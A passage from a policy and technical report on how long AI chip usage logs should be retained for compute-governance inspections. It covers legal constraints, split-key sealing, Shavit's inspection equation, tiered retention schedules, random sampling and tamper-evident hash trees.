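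This distinction fits billing records better than it fits a detailed log that the law requires. A provider has an ordinary business reason to record chip-hours, but may have none for keeping per-second counters for five years. Lu warns that a private company can become an agent of the government, subject to the Fourth Amendment, if it searches customers' data mainly to help the government. The Seventh Circuit doubted that the third-party doctrine covers people who have no real choice about sharing their data. If every cloud had to keep the same log, customers could argue that they had no real choice either. They could also cite *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court protected location records held by a phone company because they revealed so much about a person's movements. A company's computing history is less personal, so this argument might well fail.

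Some courts have treated a provider's terms of service as permission for a search, while others have found that customers keep their rights despite them. Lu describes one judge who accepted a policy as consent because it clearly told users the provider would help law enforcement, and rejected another that mentioned this only in passing. A contract that specifies which readings the provider keeps, for how long, and who may see them would probably hold up better in court than a general clause about monitoring.

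Providers might also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are more lenient about required disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu expects this leniency to cover a report of when a training run took place and how much compute it used, but is less sure about a report that a model could assist an attack, because the provider would have to form an opinion. A classifier's label, such as "this customer was training a model", falls somewhere between the two because it is inferred from factual readings and may be wrong.

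A demand for memory copies could raise a more serious problem if the customer has encrypted the data, because the government might then have to order the provider to write software that breaks the provider's own protection. Lu argues that such an order would probably be unconstitutional compelled speech. Counters and totals avoid this problem because nobody has to decrypt anything to read them.

### Trade secrets, the AI Act and personal data

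Trade-secret law can protect information against rivals as well as governments. Under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others don't generally know it. The EU's trade-secrets directive has a similar test. Information about a developer's efficiency or the record of a failed experiment could qualify.

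A log doesn't normally lose that protection when its owner sends it to a regulator under a duty of confidentiality, but it might if it's left on a dashboard that hundreds of contractors can open. An owner should therefore restrict access, encrypt the log and sign confidentiality terms with anyone who receives a copy. A developer that rents its chips needs such terms with the cloud provider. The law doesn't require early deletion, though a short retention period would be further evidence that the owner took secrecy seriously.

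In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that enforce the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and they must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. An authority that had copied a year of per-second counters to check one training run would have trouble justifying the data unrelated to that run. The deletion rule sets no number of days, and it covers only the authority's copy, not the chip owner's original.

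The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to most readings from a company's chips. It can apply if the log names the engineer who submitted each job, or if a freelancer rents a chip under their own name. Whoever keeps the log may then store the data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, a principle called storage limitation. Replacing names with codes doesn't exempt the data if someone can still match the codes to people.

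The keeper can reduce this problem by identifying jobs by project instead of by person. Investigators need to know which chips worked on a job and when, but rarely who started it. If they do need a name, they may be able to find it in the company's personnel records.

A law could require longer retention, but it would have to be proportionate. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years, partly because the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime. A rule limited to very large clusters would be easier to defend than one that covered every cloud customer. It would also match O'Gara and colleagues' advice to monitor only the highest-risk hardware.

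### Deleting the logs or sealing them

The simplest argument for early deletion is that nobody can steal a deleted record. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of breaking into the archive. A day's readings would then have a 0.5% chance of theft if the keeper deleted them after 90 days, but an 18% chance if the keeper kept them for ten years. A thief who breaks into a larger archive also gets more history at once.

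On the other hand, a log probably becomes less valuable to rivals as it ages. The end date of a training run is worth a lot before the model's release and very little afterwards. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly this value falls, so the table uses three assumed rates. It shows the commercial value a thief would obtain, as a share of the value of an archive kept forever. In each column, every day's readings are equally valuable when new and lose half their value over the period shown at the top.

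| Records kept for | Half the value gone in 3 months | Half gone in 1 year | Half gone in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 90 days | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| 1 year | 94% | 50% | 21% |
| 5 years | Almost 100% | 97% | 69% |

If logs lose their value quickly, most of the harm to the owner comes from recent records, which any useful schedule has to keep for a while. Extending retention from one year to five would then add little harm. Early deletion helps the owner more if logs lose their value slowly. So people who favor early deletion because old logs are dangerous can't also rely heavily on the claim that old logs lose their value.

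Some information may hardly lose value with age. A military customer's habits could interest a foreign intelligence service for decades, and better analysis could make old waveforms more revealing. Deletion also offers little protection against an undetected intruder. Someone who copied new readings every day for a year would have a year's history, even if the owner deleted each reading after 30 days.

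The alternative is to keep the detailed logs but make them hard to open. Baker and colleagues discuss this for training data and users' prompts, which are more sensitive than counters. They suggest that data owners could keep their own logs and submit them on request, or that the keeper could encrypt the data and store it in a secure building in the owner's country. They also suggest deleting the data after a short period, perhaps days, especially if checks have found no discrepancies. The options can be combined.

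Leaving the log with the chip owner avoids creating one archive that holds the secrets of every monitored company. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a monitoring agency with access to so much sensitive information would become a target. Inspectors also don't need to take copies away. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA's nuclear inspectors read the logs of monitoring devices on site, under the facility owner's supervision. But the owner could destroy the log or refuse to open it. A cryptographic commitment would let inspectors detect changes to the log, but it wouldn't help them recover a log that was lost.

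Split keys reduce the owner's control. The keeper encrypts the log and divides the key into shares, a method called secret sharing. The owner, the investigator and a neutral body might each hold one share, and recovering the key would take any two shares. The investigator and the neutral body could then open the log over the owner's objection.

If opening the log required all three shares, the owner could veto any request, and losing a single share would make the log unreadable. With a 1% chance that each holder loses its share, the key would be lost 3% of the time if all three were required, but only 0.03% of the time if any two were enough. A separate key for each day and each rack of chips would let investigators open the records from the example run's 116 days while leaving other records sealed. In a cloud, customers could hold a share for the chips they rent, so that the provider couldn't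 browse their history.

Who holds the keys matters as much as the mathematics. In the 1990s, the American government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let agencies with legal authority listen in. Two federal agencies each held part of every chip's key, so callers who distrusted the government had no independent key holder to protect them. O'Gara and colleagues recount that objections over privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept the chips from being widely adopted.

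| Arrangement | What remains exposed | Main risk to the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Early deletion | Recent readings, plus anything an intruder has already copied | A violation comes to light after the evidence has gone |
| Sealed with the owner | The full history, to insiders and to courts in the owner's country | The owner destroys the log or won't open it |
| Sealed with the investigator | Every monitored company's history, if the keys leak | Owners refuse to take part |
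| Sealed under split keys | The full history, if enough key holders collude or obey court orders | Key holders lose their shares or refuse to act |

None of the sealed arrangements removes legal exposure. An opponent in a lawsuit can ask a court for records that exist, and a government can order key holders in its territory to cooperate. Only deleting the records on a fixed schedule, before any dispute arises, prevents both.

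Investigators could limit exposure further by never reading the log. Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test could run on confidential data and output only yes or no. For example, an agreed program might check whether any group of chips worked together on a computation of more than 10^26 FLOP. The program would have to run on a computer that both sides trust, and it could answer only questions that someone had thought of in advance.

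Logs of per-second counters can be encrypted and left with the owner, with the decryption key split among several parties. This looks better than deleting the logs within weeks, as long as the owner trusts those parties and the courts that could compel them to unlock the logs. An owner who doesn't trust them should insist on deletion. Encrypted storage suits waveforms less well, because they cost far more to store and may reveal more as they age. Names of individual users should be deleted first, since investigators seldom need them and the GDPR gives whoever keeps the logs a legal reason to remove them.

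## Setting the retention period for each tier

The fine tier has two uses that need very different retention periods. Inspectors who visit on a schedule need the detailed records to last until the next visit, but someone who opens an inquiry after a training run has ended needs them to last much longer.

### Records for regular inspections

If inspectors come every 90 days and read all the new records, the detailed tier has to cover 90 days plus a margin for late visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* has cloud providers report only twice a year, so an auditor would need at least six months of detailed records to check each report.

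The example run lasts 116 days, so no 90-day window contains all of it. At most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP of the run falls within any one window. This is below the threshold of 10^26, so an inspector who judged each window separately would never see a violation. At each inspection, the inspector therefore has to write a short note for the next one, listing the chips that worked together and how much compute they had done so far. Keeping detailed records for 90 days is enough if inspectors have that note. Otherwise they would need to see the whole run at once, and if the run ended just after a visit, its first readings would be about 206 days old by the next one.

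Inspections can also run late, sometimes because the owner delays them. A retention schedule can guard against this by letting the keeper delete a day's readings only after an inspection has covered that day. Baker and colleagues describe a harsher safeguard for a related kind of record, in which a chip regularly sends out certificates of its work and loses some functions if it doesn't receive confirmation of receipt in time.

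### Shavit's inspection equation

How often should inspectors come? Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how many chips they would have to examine to catch a large run. In his design, each chip saves a snapshot of the model's weights at random moments, about once every ten days, and stores a short fingerprint of it. The inspector then reads the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. The equation is easier to follow in two lines:

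q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm))

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (Tm ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Chips to examine at each inspection |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP |
| a | FLOP one chip does in a day |
| T | Length of the run in days |
| C | Chips the owner has |
| f | Snapshots each chip saves per day, on average |
| Tm | Days between inspections |
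| q | Chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes the run |

A run of H FLOP over T days needs H ÷ aT chips, so H ÷ aTC is the share of the owner's chips used in the run. The exponential expression is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot between inspections. With a snapshot every ten days and an inspection every 30, that chance is 95%. The product of that chance and the share of chips used is q. The ratio of logarithms is the number of chips an inspector must examine to detect the run with probability p. The last factor divides that number among the inspections during the run.

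One row of Shavit's table is close to the example run. It concerns a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP by an owner with 100,000 H100s, and the inspector wants a 90% chance of catching it. The table's figures match a run that lasts a year at the chips' full speed, which takes 4,030 chips, or 4% of the total:

q = 0.0403 × 0.95 = 0.038

ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.038) = 59

The table gives 60 chips a year after rounding up, or about five a month.

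A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the owner could have stopped before reaching it. The equation therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, and Shavit suggests halving H to compensate. For the example run, this makes H 5 × 10^25, and only snapshots from the last 58 days count. A quarter of the reference cluster's chips take part, so q is much higher than in the table, but the inspector has less time and again needs to check about five chips a month.

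With inspections 30 days apart, a chip must keep each fingerprint for at least 30 days so that it survives until someone reads it. Shavit adds that detection can take one more interval if a run doesn't fit between inspections. His guarantee still holds because the fingerprints stay on the chip after the run. A chip that deletes them should therefore keep them for 60 days first.

The developer has to keep its own records for longer. To explain a snapshot, it must produce a training transcript, which consists of the training data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. The inspector checks the transcript by repeating parts of the training. A transcript has to go back to the start of the run, so the developer would have to keep the oldest part of the example run's transcript for up to 176 days. It also needs transcripts for small runs, because a snapshot alone doesn't show how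 large its run was.

An interval of about a month between inspections suits a log of snapshot fingerprints. Inspecting every six months would save little work, since the yearly sample in Shavit's row falls only from 60 chips to 57, and the fingerprints would have to be kept six times as long. Weekly inspections would raise the sample to 113 chips, because half the chips would not yet have saved a snapshot. Per-second counters record every day, so their snapshot term is effectively 1, and the interval can depend on how quickly the investigator wants an answer.

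Short retention depends on these inspections happening, and Shavit's estimate of the staff they need is fairly encouraging. It would take about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### Records for inquiries that open later

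For an inquiry that opens after the run, the retention period has to satisfy a different condition:

retention period ≥ length of the run + delay until suspicion + time to issue a hold

Suppose someone becomes suspicious six months after the 116-day example run ends, and a regulator takes two weeks to issue a hold. Saving the complete run then requires keeping records for 116 + 180 + 14 = 310 days. If suspicion arises a year after the run ends, the requirement is 495 days. NVIDIA's 365-day default would save the complete run only if suspicion arose within 235 days of the run's end.

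If readings are kept for 90 days, those from the first 26 days of the run are deleted before it finishes. Anyone who becomes suspicious more than 76 days after the run ends can't save any of the readings.

An inquiry may need only a month of hourly readings to show that chips stopped together. If totals kept for longer cover the rest of the run, the investigator can put 30 days in the formula instead of the full 116. In the six-month case, this cuts the required retention period from 310 days to 224.

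A schedule also has to specify when each retention period starts. The EU's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had developers keep each version of a model's documentation until ten years after they withdrew the model from the market. In the final *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the ten years start when the model is placed on the market. For a model that stays on the market for four years, retention therefore ends four years earlier than under the draft.

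The retention period for each reading in a chip's usage log could start on the day the keeper receives it. Starting at the end of the run would work poorly, because an owner who hides a run won't report when it ended. Starting when the reading is taken would be better, but an owner could delay sending the reading until it had expired. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which concerns checks on AI workflows, avoids a similar problem by counting from the moment a record's commitment enters a shared ledger.

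### Short retention and late inquiries

The main objection to deleting detailed records early is that many inquiries will begin after the records are gone. A whistleblower may speak only after leaving the company, or a model may turn out to be far more capable than expected from its declared compute.

How serious this is depends on how long suspicion takes to arise, and nobody appears to have measured that for AI training. For illustration, assume half of all inquiries open within a year of the activity, half of the remainder within the next year, and so on. The last column measures the delay from the end of the example run and allows two weeks for a hold.

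| Detailed records kept for | Inquiries that find a given day's readings | Inquiries that can save the complete example run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6% | None |
| 90 days | 16% | None |
| 1 year | 50% | 36% |
| 3 years | 87.5% | 84% |
| 5 years | 97% | 96% |

On this assumption, keeping detailed records for 90 days would fail five out of six inquiries. This result depends heavily on the assumed delay. If half of inquiries opened within three months, keeping the records for 90 days would serve half of them, and keeping them for a year would serve 94%. If it took three years for half to open, keeping the records for a year would serve only 21%.

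The objection has to be weighed against the risk that old records will be stolen. If a log's commercial value also halves every year, longer retention raises both the share of inquiries the log can serve and, at the same rate, the value a thief could take. Keeping detailed records longer is easiest to justify when suspicion takes years to arise and the readings lose their commercial value within months.

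### Holds and hourly totals

Even with short retention, a hold can save the records that matter if something looks wrong early. Suppose the owner leaves the example run out of its declarations, and the investigator compares metered totals with declared work every month. The run does 10^25 FLOP in its first 12 days. A rule that automatically imposed a hold whenever more than 10^25 FLOP was unexplained would take effect within about six weeks, before a 90-day tier had deleted any of the run's records.

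If the owner instead declares the run as answering chatbot queries, the totals match and the rule never applies. It also doesn't apply when the first sign of trouble comes from outside the logs. Holds therefore help with omissions that a routine check can find, but do little for the late inquiries the objection is about. They also need limits, because a hold on a whole cluster would preserve every customer's detailed history. Naming the chips and dates would usually be enough.

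A middle tier of totals is more useful for late inquiries. Hourly totals for every chip cost almost nothing to store, and an investigator can use them to find a group of chips that worked together, date its run and estimate its compute. If the keeper held them for three years, they would still be available for 87.5% of inquiries under the one-year assumption. Daily totals would protect customers better, but the investigator could no longer see most of the pauses that the chips shared.

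Hourly and daily totals do not show what kind of work the chips did. An owner could claim that a long synchronized run was a scientific simulation, and the detailed readings needed to test that claim would already have been deleted.

### Keeping a small random sample for years

The keeper could preserve some evidence about the kind of work by saving a random sample of the detailed records and deleting the rest on time. The sample could be drawn in chip-days, each containing all the per-second readings from one chip for one day. The example run used 25,000 chips for 116 days, or 2.9 million chip-days. If the keeper saves one chip-day in 100,000, about 29 from the run will remain, and the chance that none remain is negligible.

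Over the same 116 days, the keeper would save about 116 chip-days from the whole reference cluster. If a classifier labels 29 of them as training, about a quarter of the cluster's time went into training. The long-lived total for those days is 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate for training is 10^26 FLOP. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, even if the classifier makes no mistakes and the other 75,000 chips did no training.

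These figures are calculations loosely based on Shavit's proposal to examine a random sample of chips. They assume that a random sample of usage records is saved for years instead, an approach nobody appears to have tested.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose the closest published design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It records a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data center. The owner stores the data itself for as long as the agreement requires, and the investigator asks to check random pieces. They calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% were false, however large the archive. The same calculation applies to a sample of chip-days, but a full archive also lets the investigator follow up a suspicious record by asking for the records around it, which is impossible once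 those have been deleted.

For this reason, the sample can't show by itself that the 29 chip-days came from one run. The keeper saves only about one chip a day, so there is seldom a second chip with which to compare pauses. The same 29 could have come from hundreds of small, lawful runs. Nor can the sample date a run to better than a few days or identify the model. It misses small runs too:

| Size of run at the reference speed | Expected chip-days in the sample | Chance that none remain |
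|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 | Negligible |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 | 6% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.3 | 75% |

Hourly totals make up for the main weakness. If they show that the 29 chips were in a group of 25,000 that paused and resumed together, a label on a few of those chips is evidence about the whole group. The two records are much more useful together, so they should have the same retention period.

Another option is to save every chip's readings for one random hour each month. Each hour would take about 83 gigabytes in the reference cluster, and about four would be saved during the example run. The readings might show which chips moved through their training steps together, though this would need testing. They would also expose every customer's activity in that hour, whereas a sampled chip-day exposes only one chip's.

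The sample is useful only if the owner can't predict or influence it. An owner who knew which chips the keeper would sample tomorrow could give them innocent work for the day. It is safest for the owner to commit to the day's records before the draw. The coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues use for a different purpose in their device would suit this draw. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them. As long as one side chose its number honestly, the other can't steer the result.

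The owner could still claim that a disk failure destroyed the selected records. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* acknowledges that nobody can tell a refusal from a network failure or an error by the person asking, and gives a missing record the same consequence as a false one. A sampling rule needs a similar safeguard, such as immediately copying the selected records to a second keeper and limiting how many may go missing.

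The rate of one chip-day in 100,000 is only an illustration. A year's sample at that rate takes about 7 gigabytes. Even continuous current waveforms for the same chip-days would take only about 13 terabytes a year. Saving one chip-day in 1,000 would cut the sampling error to a tenth and leave nearly 3,000 chip-days from the example run, but it would also expose a hundred times as much of the owner's history.

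### Retention schedules already in use

Tiered retention schedules are ordinary practice in computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that cloud companies set a retention period for each kind of record based on its sensitivity and its business or legal use. The schedules in this table cover the health of computers, storage and networks.

| System | Most detailed records | Intermediate records | Longest-lived records |
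|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CloudWatch, for cloud services | Readings less than a minute apart, 3 hours | One-minute readings, 15 days; five-minute, 63 days | Hourly readings, 455 days |
| NetApp's Data Infrastructure Insights, for data storage | Hourly readings, 14 or 35 days for many components | Daily readings, 13 months | Monthly capacity figures, 14 months and beyond |
| Cisco's Nexus Dashboard, for networks | Records of individual data flows, 7 days | None | Interface statistics, 30 days |

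AWS's *GetMetricStatistics* sets out the CloudWatch retention periods, which come closest to a tiered schedule for chip logs because the service combines short readings into longer ones as they age. Under this schedule, an investigator could see the complete example run in hourly readings until 339 days after it ended, and no readings would remain after 455 days.

NetApp's *How historical data is retained for Reporting* lists retention periods for hourly data of 14 days for disks and virtual machines, 35 days for switch ports, and 13 months for applications and host computers. Monthly capacity figures are the only records in its table without a fixed end to retention. A schedule for chip logs could also vary by type of data, for example by keeping FLOP totals longer than readings of memory use.

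Cisco deletes alerts 30 days after they clear but keeps active ones visible, which works like an automatic hold. Operators can export flow records to their own archive, but this doesn't extend how long the product keeps them.

These tools keep detail for days or weeks because engineers usually notice faults quickly. Retention periods set for investigations tend to be longer. In May 2026, the White House told federal agencies in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* to store enough logs to investigate a network break-in. According to *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, a blog post by Elastic, which sells log-search software, agencies must keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year. The previous requirement was 30 months, and Elastic lists high storage costs among the problems that requirement caused.

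Under the earlier rules, agencies kept full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours. A spokesperson for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, told Nextgov that this was long enough to confirm whether an alert was genuine while limiting the cost (*CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate*, 2023). A chip schedule could similarly keep electrical waveforms for a few days, long enough to check an alarm.

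AI companies also keep logs of customers' prompts for only a short time. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days unless the law requires longer, and that Google's Vertex AI keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity. Google's rule resembles the option of keeping only the chip readings from around the time of an alarm.

European law comes closest to combining long and short periods for a regulator's benefit. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) explains that the AI Act sets two periods for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market, while Article 19 requires them to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Neither article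 requires the provider to keep the model itself available for testing, so a regulator in the ninth year might have a description of the system but no way to check it.

The ten-year period in the general-purpose code also covers documentation rather than logs, and it binds only the companies that sign the code. It is still the most relevant precedent for the coarse tier, because the AI Act requires a general-purpose model's documentation to state the compute used in training. A metered total can be used to check that figure only if it is kept as long as the documentation.

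### A worked schedule

This schedule is for the reference cluster, which is inspected every 90 days, and it uses the one-year assumption about late inquiries. Each retention period starts when the keeper receives the reading.

| Tier | Records | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Per-second counters from every chip | 120 days |
| Middle | Hourly FLOP totals for every chip, and one random chip-day of counters in 100,000 | 3 years |
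| Coarse | Each chip's running total at the end of every month, and an entry for each declared job | 12 years |

The fine tier keeps records for 120 days, which covers the gap between inspections plus 30 days to allow for a late visit and for issuing a hold. It doesn't have to cover the whole example run, because the middle tier preserves the run's dates and size. Whenever the run starts, inspectors on at least one visit will find 73 or more days of its per-second readings, far more than a classifier needs.

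The keeper should hold the counters for about 213 days if inspections happen twice a year, but could hold them for only 60 days if inspections are monthly. If nobody inspects, 120 days would serve only a fifth of inquiries, so the keeper should hold the counters for at least a year. An owner who trusts sealed custody could let the keeper hold them for three years, the same as the hourly totals.

Keeping the middle tier for three years reflects a judgment about when extra time stops being worth the exposure. The third year raises the share of inquiries served by 12.5 percentage points, to 87.5%, and a fourth would add about six more. If most cases came from whistleblowers and half took more than three years to open, the keeper would need nine years of records to serve the same share. If routine audits found nearly everything, one year would be enough. The keeper has to retain the classifier's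 reference recordings for as long as the sample.

The coarse tier lasts twelve years, ten from the European code and two to cover the time between a run's first day and the model's release. If a law counted from the model's withdrawal, as the third draft did, the keeper couldn't know the end date in advance and would have to link each total to the models it helps document. Monthly totals are also a compromise. Daily totals would cost little more to store and would date a run much more precisely, so a regulator who expects many late inquiries should ask for them.

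Suppose the example run starts on 1 March 2027 and ends on 25 June, and the owner declares it as scientific simulation. The run's first per-second readings expire on 29 June and its last on 23 October. Investigators who open an inquiry in January 2029 would still find hourly totals for a group of 25,000 chips, along with about 29 chip-days of counters that could show the work was training. By 2033, investigators would have only the monthly totals and the owner's declaration that the work was a simulation.

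## Reducing detailed records to totals and deleting them

After the keeper deletes the per-second counters, nobody can correct a mistake in the totals made from them. The roll-up should therefore start as soon as the readings arrive, and deletion should come last. In the worked schedule, the keeper would add up each hour's readings immediately but delete them 120 days later, which leaves about four months to find errors. The steps, in order, are:

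1. Close the hour and sign it. The chip, or the software beside it, stops accepting readings for that hour and signs a short fingerprint of them.
2. Add up the readings to get the hour's total.
3. Store a few summary statistics beside the total: the number of readings, the maximum, the minimum and a histogram of activity.
4. Compare the total with the rise in the chip's own counter over the same hour.
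5. Let the investigator pick some hours at random and recompute their totals from the readings.
6. Set aside any records that a hold or the long-lived sample covers, then delete the rest.
7. Record the deletion.

Nobody appears to have published this whole sequence for AI chips. Several of its cryptographic parts come from *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), which implements and tests a log for ordinary servers that shows whether anyone has altered it.

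Signing once an hour instead of once a second saves a lot of computation. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, signatures took 83% of the processing time for each new entry, so they suggest letting one signature cover a batch of entries. One signature per chip per hour comes to 28 a second for the reference cluster, while a single core of their 2009 test machine could produce about 2,100 a second. But an owner who controls the software has up to an hour to change a reading before it is signed. If a reading arrives after its hour has closed, the keeper should add it as a dated correction and leave the signed record unchanged.

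The histogram keeps some of the information that a total loses. A chip that runs at 80% of peak speed for half an hour and then idles has the same hourly total as one that runs at 40% throughout. With ten bands of activity, the histogram puts half the first chip's 3,600 readings in the lowest band and half in a high one, while all the second chip's readings fall in a middle band. A 17-minute stop adds about 1,020 readings to the lowest band, so the histogram measures the stop's length more reliably than the hourly total does. Because it doesn't keep the order of the readings, it dates the stop no more precisely. All these figures take about 50 bytes per chip per hour, or 44 gigabytes a year for the reference cluster.

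The strength of the counter check depends on where the readings came from. If each reading is the difference between two successive values of the counter, the readings must add up to the counter's rise over the hour. A mismatch then means that a reading is missing, duplicated or altered. The check can't detect a faulty counter, so the keeper also needs an independent measurement, such as energy use. If the readings come from a separate source, small mismatches are normal. For example, a timing error of one second at each end of the hour changes the total by up to 0.06%.

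As with the long-lived sample, the investigator should draw the hours for the spot check only after the keeper has signed the totals. If 1% of the hourly totals were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An owner who understated the whole example run would have falsified a quarter of the cluster's hourly totals during those 116 days, and 17 random checks from that period would have a 99% chance of exposing this. The checks only test whether the totals match the readings, so they would miss false totals computed from false readings.

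### Counters that overflow or restart

A 64-bit (eight-byte) counter of single operations is too small for a reference chip. At peak speed, it would reach its maximum in 5.1 hours and restart from zero. Software that reads it every hour can correct for this by adding 2^64 whenever the value falls. But if two days of readings are missing, nobody can tell from the counter how many times it restarted.

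Counting in billions of FLOP would make the same counter last about 585,000 years, but the chip must carry the remainder forward. If it rounded each piece of work down separately, an owner could split a computation into pieces of just under a billion operations, and none of them would add to the total.

Counters that restart from zero, as NVIDIA's energy counter does when someone reloads the driver, are harder to handle. Suppose the counter reads 900, then 950, then 20 after a reload, then 70. The keeper should add the rises of 50, 20 and 50 to get 120, but this total omits the energy used between the reading of 950 and the reload. The omission is trivial if readings are taken every second, but could be most of a day's consumption if they are taken once a day.

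The counter also doesn't always read lower after a restart. If it reads 50, restarts from zero, and reaches 60 by the next reading, the keeper sees an ordinary rise of 10. NVIDIA collects the time each machine last booted, which helps identify restarts of the whole machine, but an operator can reload the driver without rebooting. Each reading should therefore include a reset number that goes up by one at every restart and is stored in memory that survives a power cut. NVIDIA's chips already keep lifetime counts of memory errors, so a lifetime counter for compute would extend an existing practice.

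### Fixing a day's readings with a hash tree

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value, 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single digit of the data produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Signing the hash is therefore a simple way to commit to the data.

A hash tree lets the keeper commit to a whole day of readings and still prove facts about a single second. For one chip, the keeper hashes each of the day's 86,400 readings (one per second, covering all metrics), then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. If someone changes a reading, every hash above it changes too, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates with a tree of four records.

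To prove that a particular reading belongs to the day, the keeper supplies the reading and the neighboring hash at each level. The investigator recalculates the hashes up to the top and compares the result with the signed root. Sixteen levels have room for only 65,536 readings, while 17 have room for 131,072. The proof therefore needs 17 hashes:

17 × 32 bytes = 544 bytes

An older method, the hash chain, combines each entry with the hash of everything before it, so proving that an entry is in the log requires every entry between it and the latest hash. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison on a log of 80 million entries, the proof for a randomly chosen entry took about 3 kilobytes with their tree and would have taken about 800 megabytes with a chain.

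The keeper can split the day's readings into 24 hourly trees of 12 levels each, joined by five more levels. The proof still takes 17 hashes, and the keeper can sign each hour's root separately. Another 17 levels can join the roots of all 100,000 chips, so a single 32-byte value commits the keeper to the whole cluster's readings for a day.

The investigator has to receive the roots promptly, because an owner who still holds the only copy could rebuild the tree around false readings. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log exposes tampering only if someone checks it. A keeper could also show different histories to different auditors. Their design counters this by having auditors compare the roots they have received and check a short proof that a later root includes everything the earlier one did. The proofs were 1.2 to 2.5 kilobytes in their tests.

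The tree can also hold the totals. Each point in the tree stores a summary of everything below it, and the hashes cover these summaries. Crosby and Wallach call this Merkle aggregation. Their example is the largest transaction in a bank's log, but sums work the same way. The investigator can then follow one reading to the top and check at every level that the two parts add up to the stated sum.

Their method also supports what they call safe deletion. Auditors set a rule for which entries the keeper must retain. The keeper deletes the rest but retains a hash and a summary for each deleted part of the tree, which prove that nothing in that part met the rule. In one test on four million entries, keeping only those from one server removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree. A keeper of chip logs could use the method to prove that it had deleted nothing under a hold. The rule would have to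 use facts already in each record, such as the chip's serial number and the date, because nobody knows in advance which records a hold will cover.

Once part of the tree is deleted, the keeper can't produce proofs about individual entries in it, so Crosby and Wallach require audits that depend on those entries to be done first. The spot check must be done before deletion for the same reason.

The remaining root can confirm that a surviving copy of the data is genuine, but nobody can use it to recover deleted data. If a former employee produces a copy of one day's readings three years later, an investigator can rebuild the tree from that copy, and if the root matches, the copy is genuine. A copy with rounded readings or one missing second would fail. Keeping all 24 hourly roots lets the investigator still confirm the hours that are intact. These roots take 77 megabytes a day for the reference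 cluster.

Old hashes can reveal data that is easy to guess. An activity reading in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so anyone who has its hash can find the reading by trying them all. To prevent this, the keeper should add a long random number to each reading before hashing it and delete that number along with the reading. Keeping the root long-term also creates a risk for the owner, because a thief can use it to convince buyers that stolen readings are real.

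### Letting the owner keep the bulky part

Shavit's monitoring scheme is a published precedent for storing the large and small parts of a record separately. Each snapshot of the model's weights goes to long-term storage that the owner controls. The chip keeps just the snapshot's hash, in memory that only its firmware (built-in control software) can write to. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server the investigator trusts, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

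With a snapshot about every ten days, a chip would accumulate nine hashes in 90 days, or 288 bytes. The matching snapshots could take up to 720 gigabytes if the weights filled the chip's memory. An inspector who reads a hash can ask the owner for the snapshot, and only the original data will match the hash. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

Usage logs could be split the same way, with the investigator keeping the hourly roots and totals and the owner keeping the 2 terabytes of readings that arrive each day. But Shavit's scheme divides records by size and requires both parts to be kept until the inspection. Under tiered retention, the owner may delete the readings after 120 days, and missing readings are not evidence of wrongdoing after that. The deletion record lets the investigator tell whether the owner deleted them too early.

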